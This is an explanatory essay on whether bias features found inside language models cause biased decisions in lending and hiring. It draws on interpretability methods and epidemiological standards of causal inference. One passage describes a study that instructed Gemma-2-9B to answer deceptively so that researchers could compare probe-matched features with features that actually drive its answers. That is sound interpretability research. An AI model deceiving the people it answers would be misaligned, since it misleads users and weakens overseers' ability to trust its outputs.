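# When a Bias Feature Found Inside a Model Can Be Said to Cause Biased Outputs

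## The claim that an internal feature causes biased outputs

A bias feature is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that researchers believe causes the model to treat otherwise identical cases differently by gender, race or a similar attribute. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what neural networks do by examining their internal computations. Its methods can locate patterns that respond to female names, for example, or to names common among Black Americans, and some researchers have built corrections that act on such patterns. Locating a pattern does not establish that it causes the unequal decisions. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a disease is more common among people with some exposure, and many of their standards for inferring a cause from an association also apply to models.

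### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and updates them in a series of steps called layers. Each layer uses the current numbers to calculate what to add to them. Gemma-3-12B, a mid-sized Google model, has 48 layers. These intermediate numbers are called activations. After the last layer, the numbers for the final token determine the probability of each possible next token. A model asked for a lending decision therefore assigns one probability to "approve" and another to "deny".

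Most researchers look for meaning in directions rather than in single neurons. A neuron is one entry in such a list, and single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of thing at once, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, as long as the activation list. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a number that measures how strongly the direction is present for a given input. If that number is high for female names and low for male ones, a researcher may label the direction "female". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard this picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. They also make causal relevance part of their definition of a feature. That would settle the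 point in dispute by definition, so it is better to define a feature more loosely, as a direction or learned unit that someone takes to stand for something.

Researchers find features mainly with probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled activations, where the label might be the group that an applicant's name belongs to. If the probe labels new cases correctly, the activations contain that information in some form. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to express each activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. After training, researchers inspect the texts that activate a direction and give it a name.

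Other methods change the activations while the model is running. Ablation removes a feature or component by setting it to zero, to its average or to an unrelated value. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, substitutes an activation from the first run for the corresponding activation in the second, and checks whether the output shifts toward the first run's output. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations to push the output one way. The activation *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength of the push.

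### Measuring a biased output

Researchers need to establish that a model's outputs are biased before they can ask what causes the bias, and they usually measure bias with matched pairs. The design comes from labour economics. In a 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés and found that otherwise identical résumés drew more callbacks with White-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the same design to language models, using 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The two candidates in a pair share their education, employment history, age and gender, and differ only in whether their name is distinctively Black or distinctively White. The output gap is the difference in decisions between the two halves of such pairs.

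Models suit this test better than people do because a model, unlike an employer, can judge the same applicant twice with no memory of the first judgment. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) treat the model as a fixed function *y* = *G*(*x*). If one element of the input *x* changes and the rest stays the same, that element accounts for the whole difference between the two outputs, as long as the model runs without random sampling. A matched pair therefore establishes that the name changed the decision. It doesn't establish what about the name mattered, since names also carry hints of social class and foreignness, a limit that Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) acknowledge in their own audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. It also doesn't show how the name affected the decision inside the model, which is what claims about features are meant to explain.

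In an invented example, a model judges 1,000 loan applications, each submitted twice, once with a name from group A and once with a name from group B. It approves 600 (60%) under the group-A names and 520 (52%) under the group-B names, so the output gap is 8 percentage points. The net loss of 80 approvals might consist of 95 applications that succeeded only under the A name, offset by 15 that succeeded only under the B name. A researcher then finds a feature inside the model, F, that is more active for group B, with an average strength of 1.1 on the group-B copies and 0.3 on the group-A copies, and she reports that F causes the bias.

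Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took real mortgage applications, experimentally assigned each applicant's race and credit score, and asked commercial models for a recommendation. Their baseline model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants at average credit scores, and 13.3 points less often at low scores. Those applications stated race explicitly, but disparities also appeared when only the applicant's name signalled it.

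Such a gap may not exist, though. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The direction of a gap is not predictable either. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports gaps across 29 models that favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Before the researcher can claim that feature F causes a gap, she needs to measure one on her own model and task and establish its direction.

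### Six claims in one sentence

The claim "F causes the bias" can mean at least six things. In the loan example, each can be true while the next is false.

| Claim | What it means for the loan model | How it can hold while the next claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| F is encoded | F's strength reveals which group the name belongs to | F is just as strong on group-B copies that kept their approval as on those that lost it |
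| F goes together with the biased decisions | F rises most in the pairs where the model approves the A copy and refuses the B copy | The name sets off both F and a separate signal, G. Only G lowers the chance of approval, so changing F alters nothing |
| Changing F can change decisions | Forcing F up to 20 turns approvals into refusals | F never exceeds 2 on real applications, and moving it within that range changes no decision |
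| F does change decisions in ordinary use | Giving each B copy the F value of its A twin raises group-B approvals from 52% to 54% | That is 2 points out of 8. The other 6 reach the decision by other routes |
| F accounts for most of the gap | The same swap raises group-B approvals from 52% to 59% | F also responds to signs of unstable income, so deleting it makes the model a worse judge of risk |
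| F is a good target for repair | An edit to F closes the gap on new applications and leaves the assessment of risk intact | |

Encoding is the easiest of these to show. The name is in the prompt, so it would be odd if nothing in the activations reflected it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which distinguishes decodability from use, reports tests in which a cue inserted into the prompt was easiest to reconstruct at layer 3, close to where the text enters the model. The model has transformed the cue least there, so the ease of reconstructing it is not evidence that the model uses it at that layer.

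A study of Chilean surnames similarly found that a strong association need not produce a large effect on decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models to guess social status from a surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high status a probability 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet its scores for applicants who differed only in surname were practically equal. Across the eight models, the strength of the association did not reliably predict the effect on decisions (r = 0.201, p = 0.633). Eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and the associations were measured from the models' answers rather than their activations, so the result bears on features like F only by analogy.

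In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a Black- or White-associated name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The two decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other. Yet the average difference between the activations for White and Black names grew in size from about zero in the first layer to roughly 1,200 in the second-last. The researchers then added a multiple of this difference to the activations for 32 approved applications with White names. In layers 18 to 24, at the highest strength, this turned almost all of the approvals into denials.

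So the model encodes something tied to race, and changing it can change decisions, but the outputs show almost no gap for it to explain. The shifts that flipped decisions were also much larger than the average shift from changing a name. By the study's formula, a strength of 1 would reproduce the average difference between the two sets of names, and the study used strengths from 5 to 40. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) describes a similar mismatch between internal representations and behaviour in several open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect. A user's gender, race and socioeconomic status shifted the models' internal representation of that user's expertise even where tests of behaviour detected no disparity. Intervening on that representation could change the models' behaviour.

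*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence on one rung does not justify a claim on the next. The claims that F is encoded and that F goes together with the biased decisions are both about association. The claim that changing F can change decisions is about intervention. The claims about ordinary use and about the share of the gap are closer to the top rung, because they ask what the model would have decided on the same application if F had taken the value it has under a group-A name. Whether F is a good target for repair is partly an engineering question, because it depends on what else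 the edit disturbs.

Published work often blurs these differences. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten hand-picked papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions under which its measurements would support a causal conclusion. The papers tended to treat a good score on some measure, such as the effect of an ablation, as causal support in itself. A second audit, in which two people coded a sample of 30 papers, gave similar results, although some exact counts depended on the coding rules.

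### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose the bank that runs the loan model believes the researcher and deletes F. If F was a by-product of the name and a separate signal caused the gap, group-B approvals stay at 52%. As long as someone measures the gap again, the bank has only wasted some effort. If nobody does, the bank has it on record that engineers removed the race feature, and there is less pressure to keep auditing. Barez and colleagues class this as false confidence, and give the example of reporting that a harmful mechanism is gone when a backup pathway has taken over its function. They also caution that correctly identifying a mechanism, even with causal tests, does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

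A mistaken repair can also do damage. Mistral v0.3, one of the models in Cook and Kazinnik's loan tests, generally offered Black applicants with credit scores below 600 higher interest rates than white applicants with the same score, yet it was more confident about approving the Black applicants. An edit that made the model more favourable to Black applicants overall would narrow the gap in interest rates but widen the gap in approval confidence. Edits can also have side effects. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that editing activations reduced hiring bias where prompt instructions had failed, but warns that models resembling Gemma-3 may lose some general performance.

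Reducing a bias by steering an internal feature is weaker evidence than it seems that the feature caused the bias. Cook and Kazinnik built a steering direction from a model's own representations and used it to shrink the racial gap in loan terms by about a third on average, and by up to 70% in the most biased cases. This is useful in practice, but steering against the gap could reduce it even if the gap arose elsewhere in the model.

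The diagnosis also affects how much a bank should spend on repair. When Bowen and colleagues told their baseline model to "use no bias", the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 35 to 14 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Cook and Kazinnik suspect that such instructions mask a bias without removing it, and they recommend intervening on the activations. They have a case for this more invasive repair if most of the 8-point gap passes through F. If F only registers the name, editing it would do no more than adding a sentence to the prompt.

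## How epidemiologists decide whether an association is causal

In the loan example, feature F might be correlated with refusals only because the applicant's name activates both F and a separate signal that lowers the chance of approval. Epidemiologists faced the same problem in the 1950s, when they had to decide whether cigarettes cause lung cancer or are only associated with it. They settled the question without a randomized trial, and the standards they developed still influence how epidemiologists argue about causes.

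### Smoking and lung cancer

Lung cancer was rare in the nineteenth century. In the early twentieth, new cases among men rose steeply, about 15-fold in the UK, and the usual explanations were better diagnosis and car exhaust, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, a review of evidence from high-income countries. The British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill also suspected car fumes, or tarmac, when they compared lung cancer patients with similar people without the disease. Their 1950 study found instead that smoking was much more common among the patients, as *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors* recounts. Two German studies had reported similar findings in 1939 and 1943, but researchers writing in English took little notice of them until much later.

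Doll and Hill then followed more than 30,000 British doctors. Each year, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers, 0.57 per 1,000 doctors who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 per 1,000 who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 per 1,000 who smoked 25 or more. The rate among the heaviest smokers was 32 times the rate among non-smokers.

The statistician Ronald Fisher, a pioneer of randomized experiments, suggested instead that some people might inherit a constitution that both inclines them to smoke and makes them prone to lung cancer. Constitution would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together even though neither causes the other, and quitting smoking would not prevent lung cancer. A decisive test would randomly assign teenagers to smoke or not and follow them for several decades. Comparing identical twins of whom only one smokes comes close to that. Such a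 study did find more lung cancer in the smoking twins, but not until 1996.

*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) explains that time trends had refuted Fisher's hypothesis long before that. Lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, too fast for genes to have spread through the population. If Fisher had been right, people prone to lung cancer would have taken up smoking when cigarettes became popular, and the overall rate of the disease would not have changed. Time trends alone are poor evidence that smoking is harmful, since many other things became more common in the same decades. They mattered so much here because they contradicted the main rival explanation.

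The size of the association was a further problem for Fisher. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed how strong a confounder, a hidden trait in this case, would have to be to explain it. If smoking has no effect and smokers have nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The factor is 32 for the heaviest smokers in the doctors' study, so even if all of them had the trait, at most about 3% of non-smokers could have it, and nobody could name such a trait.

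### Hill's nine viewpoints

In a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*, Hill listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal. He called them viewpoints, though later textbooks often present them as criteria, and he warned that none of them was required or could prove or disprove a cause. They were meant to help decide whether any other explanation of the facts is at least as likely as cause and effect. He thought tests of statistical significance could not settle this because they address only chance.

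All nine have some counterpart inside a language model, though not all carry the same weight there.

| Viewpoint | Hill's question about a disease | Counterpart inside a model | Force inside a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? | Refusals are much more common when F is high | Weaker |
| Consistency | Do different investigators find it in different places and times? | F has the same effect with other prompts, names, measures and models | Similar |
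| Specificity | Does the exposure go with particular diseases and not with others? | Changing F changes the output gap and little else | Stronger |
| Temporality | Does the exposure come before the disease? | F arises in an earlier layer than the decision | Needs reinterpreting |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Larger changes to F change more decisions | Stronger |
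| Plausibility | Does a causal link fit current biological knowledge? | A known computation could carry F to the decision | Weaker |
| Coherence | Does a causal link conflict with known facts about the disease? | The claim fits what else researchers know about the model | Similar |
| Experiment | Does reducing the exposure reduce the disease? | Removing or replacing F narrows the output gap | Stronger |
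| Analogy | Does something similar have a known effect? | A similar feature causes bias in another model | Weaker |

Hill thought that experiments could give the strongest support for causation, but that epidemiologists could draw on them only occasionally. Researchers can routinely run experiments inside a model. They can also control the dose when measuring a gradient, or dose-response curve. Hill had to take the doctors' smoking habits as he found them, whereas a researcher can set F to ten different levels on the same application and record the probability of approval at each.

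The strength of an association is somewhat less useful as evidence of causation here. Hill dismissed the "armchair critic" who suggests that some other factor might explain the association with smoking, arguing that anything so closely tied to smoking would be easy to detect. That argument does not work for F, because a single name affects many activations at once, and a model may well contain dozens of signals that track the applicant's group as closely as F does.

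Hill had doubts about plausibility because it depends on what scientists happen to know. He cited a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd for a ship's passenger to blame typhus on vermin, which do spread it. Scientists know much less about how language models compute than about biology, and people can easily think of a story in which a feature labelled "race" affects a loan. Analogy has a similar weakness. After thalidomide and rubella, Hill would have accepted slighter evidence against another drug or virus in pregnancy. That is reasonable because human pregnancies are much alike, but models vary more, and audits of models in hiring have found gaps in different directions, or none.

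Inside a model, temporality becomes a matter of layer order. While a model processes one token, each layer can affect only the layers after it, so a feature that first appears in layer 40 cannot explain something that layer 10 has already computed. The feature may even be a result of the decision, with a high activation because the model is about to refuse. A feature's early appearance is weak evidence that it causes the decision, though, since the name is there from the start and everything that responds to it comes before the decision. Layer order is also less strict in longer answers. The model reads its own earlier words as it writes, so a late layer at one word can influence an early layer at the next.

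Specificity is probably the most disputed item on Hill's list, according to Miao's *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies* (2025). Hill's best example came from a nickel refinery in South Wales, where 16 workers died of lung cancer over ten years, when about one such death was expected. Another 11 died of nasal cancer, which is very rare, yet deaths from other causes were close to the expected number. Smoking, by contrast, causes many diseases. Miao suggests that finer measurement can restore specificity, since tobacco smoke contains over 7,000 chemicals, some of which are more closely linked to particular cancers. A feature labelled "group-B name" may likewise be a mixture of signals with different effects. Researchers can test this directly by changing F and checking which other decisions change.

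In practice, committees have not weighed the viewpoints equally. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) examined the American reports of 1964 and 1982 and found that the committees seemed to give the most weight to strength and coherence, including dose-response. For some cancers, they apparently did not apply temporality or specificity.

### Potential outcomes and confounding

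Hill declined to define causation. Many epidemiologists now define a causal effect as a difference between potential outcomes. *Y*(1) is what happens if a person smokes, and *Y*(0) is what happens if the same person does not. The effect of smoking on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a person either smokes or doesn't, so researchers estimate the average effect over a group.

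Simply comparing smokers with non-smokers may give the wrong answer:

difference between the groups = effect of smoking on the smokers + difference the groups would have shown anyway

The last term is the confounding. Suppose half of an invented population of 10,000 carries a trait like the one Fisher imagined, and that 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke. Whether or not they smoke, 10 in 1,000 carriers and 1 in 1,000 non-carriers get lung cancer. The 5,000 smokers are 4,000 carriers and 1,000 non-carriers, with 41 cases. The 5,000 non-smokers are 1,000 carriers and 4,000 non-carriers, with 14 cases. Smokers get lung cancer at almost three times the rate of non-smokers, although smoking does not cause it in this example.

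Comparing carriers only with carriers would remove the difference, but researchers can do this only if they have thought of the trait and measured it. Randomization requires neither. If a coin toss decides who smokes, about half of each group will be carriers, and each group will have about 27 cases. Every other trait, known or unknown, will also be about equally common in both groups.

In the loan test, matched pairs rule out confounding for the name's effect but not for F's. Changing the name also changes F and everything else in the model that responds to names, so adding more pairs can't separate their effects. The researcher has to change F itself to do that.

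### Seeing, intervening and asking what would have happened

In the invented population, the lung cancer rate differs between the first two rungs of Pearl's ladder. The rate among smokers, which Pearl writes as P(cancer | smoking), is 8.2 per 1,000. The rate if everyone were made to smoke, P(cancer | do(smoking)), is 5.5 per 1,000, the same as if everyone were prevented from smoking.

The top rung concerns a particular case, such as whether a patient who smoked and developed lung cancer would have stayed healthy without cigarettes. Even a perfect randomized trial doesn't answer that question. In the loan model, suppose the bank could run each application only once, under a name chosen by coin toss. It would find approval rates of about 60% and 52% and correctly conclude that the name changes the approval rate by 8 percentage points. It would not discover that, per 1,000 applications, 95 succeed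 only under the group-A name and 15 only under the group-B name. The approval rates would be the same if 80 applications succeeded only under the group-A name and none only under the group-B name.

Joshi and colleagues think most top-rung (counterfactual) claims about a model's internals can't be verified without further assumptions, because someone must specify what stays fixed when a feature changes. This is a little too pessimistic for a model that runs without random sampling. Rerunning one refused application with a lower F shows what that edit would have done to that application. But people usually want to know what would have happened if the model had never registered the applicant's group, and the rerun doesn't show that the edit is equivalent to that. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger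 than the evidence allowed.

### A marker that was not a good target

HDL (high-density lipoprotein), one of the particles that carry cholesterol in the blood, is the standard example of why acting on a good predictor can be a mistake. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. In observational studies, an increase of one standard deviation is associated with 38% lower odds of a heart attack (an odds ratio of 0.62). Drug companies therefore looked for ways to raise HDL cholesterol.

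The drug torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol. In a trial of 850 patients with inherited high cholesterol, those who took it with a statin reached an average HDL level of 81.5 mg/dL, against 52.4 on the statin alone, according to *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein*. But in ILLUMINATE, a much larger trial that was stopped early, in 2006, patients on torcetrapib had about 25% more major cardiovascular events than patients on placebo. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so this result alone could not show that HDL was irrelevant. Other drugs, including niacin, also failed to improve outcomes in large trials, as *CANHEART*, an article on HDL as a risk factor, recounts. In 2017, the REVEAL trial found that a related drug, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events by 9%. But anacetrapib also lowered LDL cholesterol, an established cause of heart disease, which could explain the benefit.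 Lowering LDL is now a main reason for interest in this class of drugs, according to Buzby (2025) in *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*.

Genetics offered a test that did not depend on any drug. Parents pass on gene variants at random, so inheriting a variant that raises HDL is like being randomly assigned to higher HDL at conception. Voight and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, used this method, called Mendelian randomization, to study one such variant in 20,913 people who had had heart attacks and 95,407 who had not. If HDL protected the heart as the observational studies suggested, carriers should have had an odds ratio of 0.87 for heart attack. Their odds ratio was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). A score built from 14 variants gave an odds ratio of 0.93 for each standard deviation of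 HDL. Its interval, 0.68 to 1.26, is compatible with a modest benefit but not with the 0.62 from observational data. For LDL, the genetic and observational results agreed on harm, with odds ratios of 2.13 and 1.54.

Confounding probably explains HDL's predictive power. *Addressing dyslipidemic risk beyond LDL-cholesterol* explains that low HDL tends to accompany other metabolic problems. The genetic evidence also has a weakness, because a variant can change several things at once, just as a name can in a model. *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* reports that later and larger datasets linked the variant Voight and colleagues used to higher levels of fats called triglycerides, which might offset a benefit from HDL. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* points to two common variants that raise HDL and are associated with less heart disease, but also to a rare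 one that raises HDL and is associated with more. Some functions of HDL particles may still matter, but it was a mistake to infer that raising HDL will prevent heart attacks from the fact that high HDL predicts fewer of them.

Genetic studies had long supported another blood particle, lipoprotein(a), as a cause of heart disease. In November 2026 the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reported that the drug pelacarsen had lowered it by 78% in more than 8,300 patients who already had cardiovascular disease, without reducing cardiovascular events. Kausik Ray, a professor of public health at Imperial College London, still considers lipoprotein(a) a cause. He suggested to Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, that treatment may have come too late, or may help only when other risks are uncontrolled. An edit to a model can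 also come too late. If layer 20 has already used F to lower the chance of approval, deleting F in layer 40 may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that F was harmless.

### Whether a cause needs a well-defined intervention

Epidemiologists disagree about which causal claims make sense. Miguel Hernán, Tyler VanderWeele and others tie causal claims to interventions that someone could specify. In their best-known example, obese people might lose weight through exercise, diet or liposuction, and each could have a different effect on mortality. "The effect of obesity on mortality" therefore has no single value, and on this view researchers should ask about exercise or diet instead.

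Vandenbroucke and colleagues call this position too restrictive. Exercise is also vague, since running and boxing may have different effects, but running is vague too, so the demand for precision never ends. In other cases the method hardly matters. Drugs lower blood pressure by several mechanisms, and the benefit is largely the same. They also object to any requirement that humans be able to carry out the intervention, because high cholesterol caused heart disease before anyone had a drug to lower it. Pearl agrees on this point and counts race as a cause of discrimination although nobody can assign it. Vandenbroucke and colleagues recommend pluralism, in which researchers use whichever concept of cause suits the problem and reach a verdict by combining different kinds of evidence and ruling out rival explanations, as they did for smoking.

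For features inside a model, the stricter camp has the stronger argument about single experiments. Setting F to zero, setting it to its average and patching in its value from the group-A copy are different interventions, just as diet and liposuction are different ways to lose weight, so "the effect of F" is ambiguous until the researcher specifies which one. If all three narrow the gap by a similar amount, the choice matters less, as with different ways of lowering blood pressure. The pluralists are more convincing about the overall verdict, because no single edit rules out every rival explanation.

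Causal knowledge may not be necessary. Broadbent and Grote (2022) argue in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* that machine learning might predict the results of public health measures without first establishing causes, and that researchers should cautiously try this. By the same reasoning, a bank could adopt any edit that closes the gap in tests. Replying to a related argument in interpretability, Joshi and colleagues say that such successes often don't last. For example, some edits to a model's knowledge stop working when the question is rephrased.

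### Experiments on a model are cheap

A model differs from a human population mainly in that anyone with access to its internals can copy, rerun and alter it at will. A researcher can put the same application through the model with and without a change to F and observe both potential outcomes, which no epidemiologist can do for a patient. She also needs no volunteers and doesn't have to wait decades for the result. Joshi and colleagues note that the work can take many runs and a good deal of human labelling, but this is little work compared with a trial like the one on lipoprotein(a).

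It is hard to know what the experiment changed. Doctors could identify a cigarette before they knew its effects, but F is a direction that a researcher chose and named, and it may represent something other than its name suggests. If she sets F to zero on a group-B application and the model approves it, she can't tell from the approval alone whether she removed the model's representation of the applicant's group, removed a sign of unstable income that shares the same direction, or produced a combination of activations that no real application would.

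## What it shows that a feature goes together with bias

Before changing anything in the model, the researcher in the loan example looked for internal activity that differs between group-A and group-B names, and found F. Most claims about bias features begin with a search like this, and sometimes the search is the only evidence for them.

### Two ways to search

A probe search starts from a concept and looks for something inside the network that matches it. The researcher first needs texts whose group she already knows. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) builds them from sentence templates about professions, traits and activities, with 340 pairs each for gender, race, religion and age. The two sentences in a pair might differ only in mentioning a White or a Black student. She runs every text through the model, records the activations *h* at one layer, and fits a list of weights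 *w* and a constant *b* so that

P(group B | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

is near 1 for group-B texts and near 0 for group-A texts. (The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.) She then measures the probe's accuracy on texts she held back. The weights *w* define a direction, and she may call that direction F.

The probe's accuracy estimates how well a classifier of its type can predict the group from the activations at that layer. The calculation does not use the loan decision, so the probe could be just as accurate on a model that approved every applicant.

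With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher already has a dictionary of features and needs to choose among them. She runs both copies of each application and calculates, for each feature *i*,

*d*ᵢ = average over all pairs of (strength on the B copy − strength on the A copy)

For F this is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. She ranks the features by *d*ᵢ, often after dividing it by how much it varies between pairs, and inspects the highest-ranked ones.

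The number *d*ᵢ estimates a causal effect, but only that of the name on the feature. Even this estimate requires the pairing, as Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) showed with Spanish sentences in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*. Sentences about men and women differ in much besides grammatical gender, and an unpaired comparison mixes all these differences. Probes trained on ordinary sentences predicted gender with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers added a copy of each sentence with the noun's gender switched, accuracy fell to around 60%, not far above chance, because much of the information the probes had used was context.

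The choice of measure also affects the ranking. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) ranks neurons by the ratio of their activation on stereotypical prompts to their activation on anti-stereotypical ones. The highest ratio was 68,598, for a neuron associated with prompts about Arabs. A ratio that large probably means the neuron barely activated on the anti-stereotypical prompts, and it is little indication of the neuron's importance. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which also selects features by how differently they respond, cautions that this selection does not show what the features represent.

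### The name may affect F and the decision separately

The simplest rival explanation is still a common cause, in which the name activates both F and the separate signal G, but only G affects the decision. F may even be highest in the pairs where the two decisions differ, because a very distinctive group-B name would raise both signals.

This is plausible because networks retain much information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy in one network trained on this data, against 82.9% in a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the word representations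 the networks started with. When those representations were random instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not the training data varied in tense.

The same paper also reports an artificial task in which a network had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. The letter *c* was inserted at random into half of the strings and was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, although less well in smaller networks, which have less room for irrelevant information.

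Information can also be present in many places but used in only a few. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček studied how BERT, an early Google language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Probes can detect whether the subject is singular or plural from the representation of any word in the sentence, but BERT uses this information only from the subject and the words that agree with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in brains. Researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

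In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) rewrote 427 requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in styles more typical of women or of men. The women's style, with more hedges and tag questions, generally drew plainer and less formal replies. Signing the request with a male or female name had no such effect, although a small Llama model encoded the names in much the same place as the writing style. Most of the tests of replies used GPT-4 instead, so the comparison is not quite direct. Still, a researcher who found a "female name" feature in the Llama model and concluded that it caused unequal replies would probably be wrong.

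In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features that match a probe overlap with the features that influence the model's answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and took an existing probe for truth. They ranked 16,384 SAE features twice, once by how closely each matched the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in the feature. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. In a stricter test, they chose features using half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing features that ranked high on both lists then changed 12.2% of the answers,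 and removing those that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%, so the contrast may be less sharp than the first result suggests.

### F may record a decision already made

Probes can often predict a model's answer before the model gives it. In earlier work with the task Tiwari and colleagues used, a probe did this best around layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. A feature in a late layer may therefore be a result of the model's decision.

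Suppose a feature equals 1 whenever the loan model is about to refuse and 0 otherwise. Its average is the refusal rate, which is 0.48 on the group-B copies and 0.40 on the group-A copies. It is higher on the B copy in 95 pairs and higher on the A copy in only 15, a difference far too large to be due to chance. An SAE ranking might well pick out this feature, and it would match the biased decisions perfectly because it is defined by what the model decides.

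F doesn't fit this description well. Its average is nearly four times as high for group B as for group A, but the model refuses group B only 1.2 times as often. The researcher can also check the 890 pairs in which both copies received the same decision. If F merely recorded the verdict, it would not differ within those pairs. It could still differ if it recorded how close the model came to refusing, so the check can't fully exclude this explanation.

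A probe for the applicant's group is less exposed to the problem. If it used only the verdict, it could at best predict "B" for every refusal and "A" for every approval, and it would be right 54% of the time.

### The probe may have learned the names itself

Suppose the 1,000 pairs use only 40 names, 20 from each group. Activations are lists of thousands of numbers, and in a space that large a linear probe can separate 40 distinct points into any two sets. The probe can therefore succeed by memorizing the individual names. Testing it on new applications won't reveal this if they use the same names.

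Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect such memorization. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags, which it could do only by memorizing them. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

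| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could have learned almost any labelling, so its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks most informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second.

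*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that there is no reason to penalize a probe for memorizing, and argues for more complex probes. This is reasonable if the question is only whether the information is present. But the claim about F also implies that the model treats group-B names as alike, and a probe that has memorized the names is no evidence of that.

Another control measures how compactly the labels can be described using the activations. Real categories need a shorter description than arbitrary ones. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy was 97.5% on real labels and 91.9% on random ones, but the descriptions took 85 and 470 kilobits, respectively.

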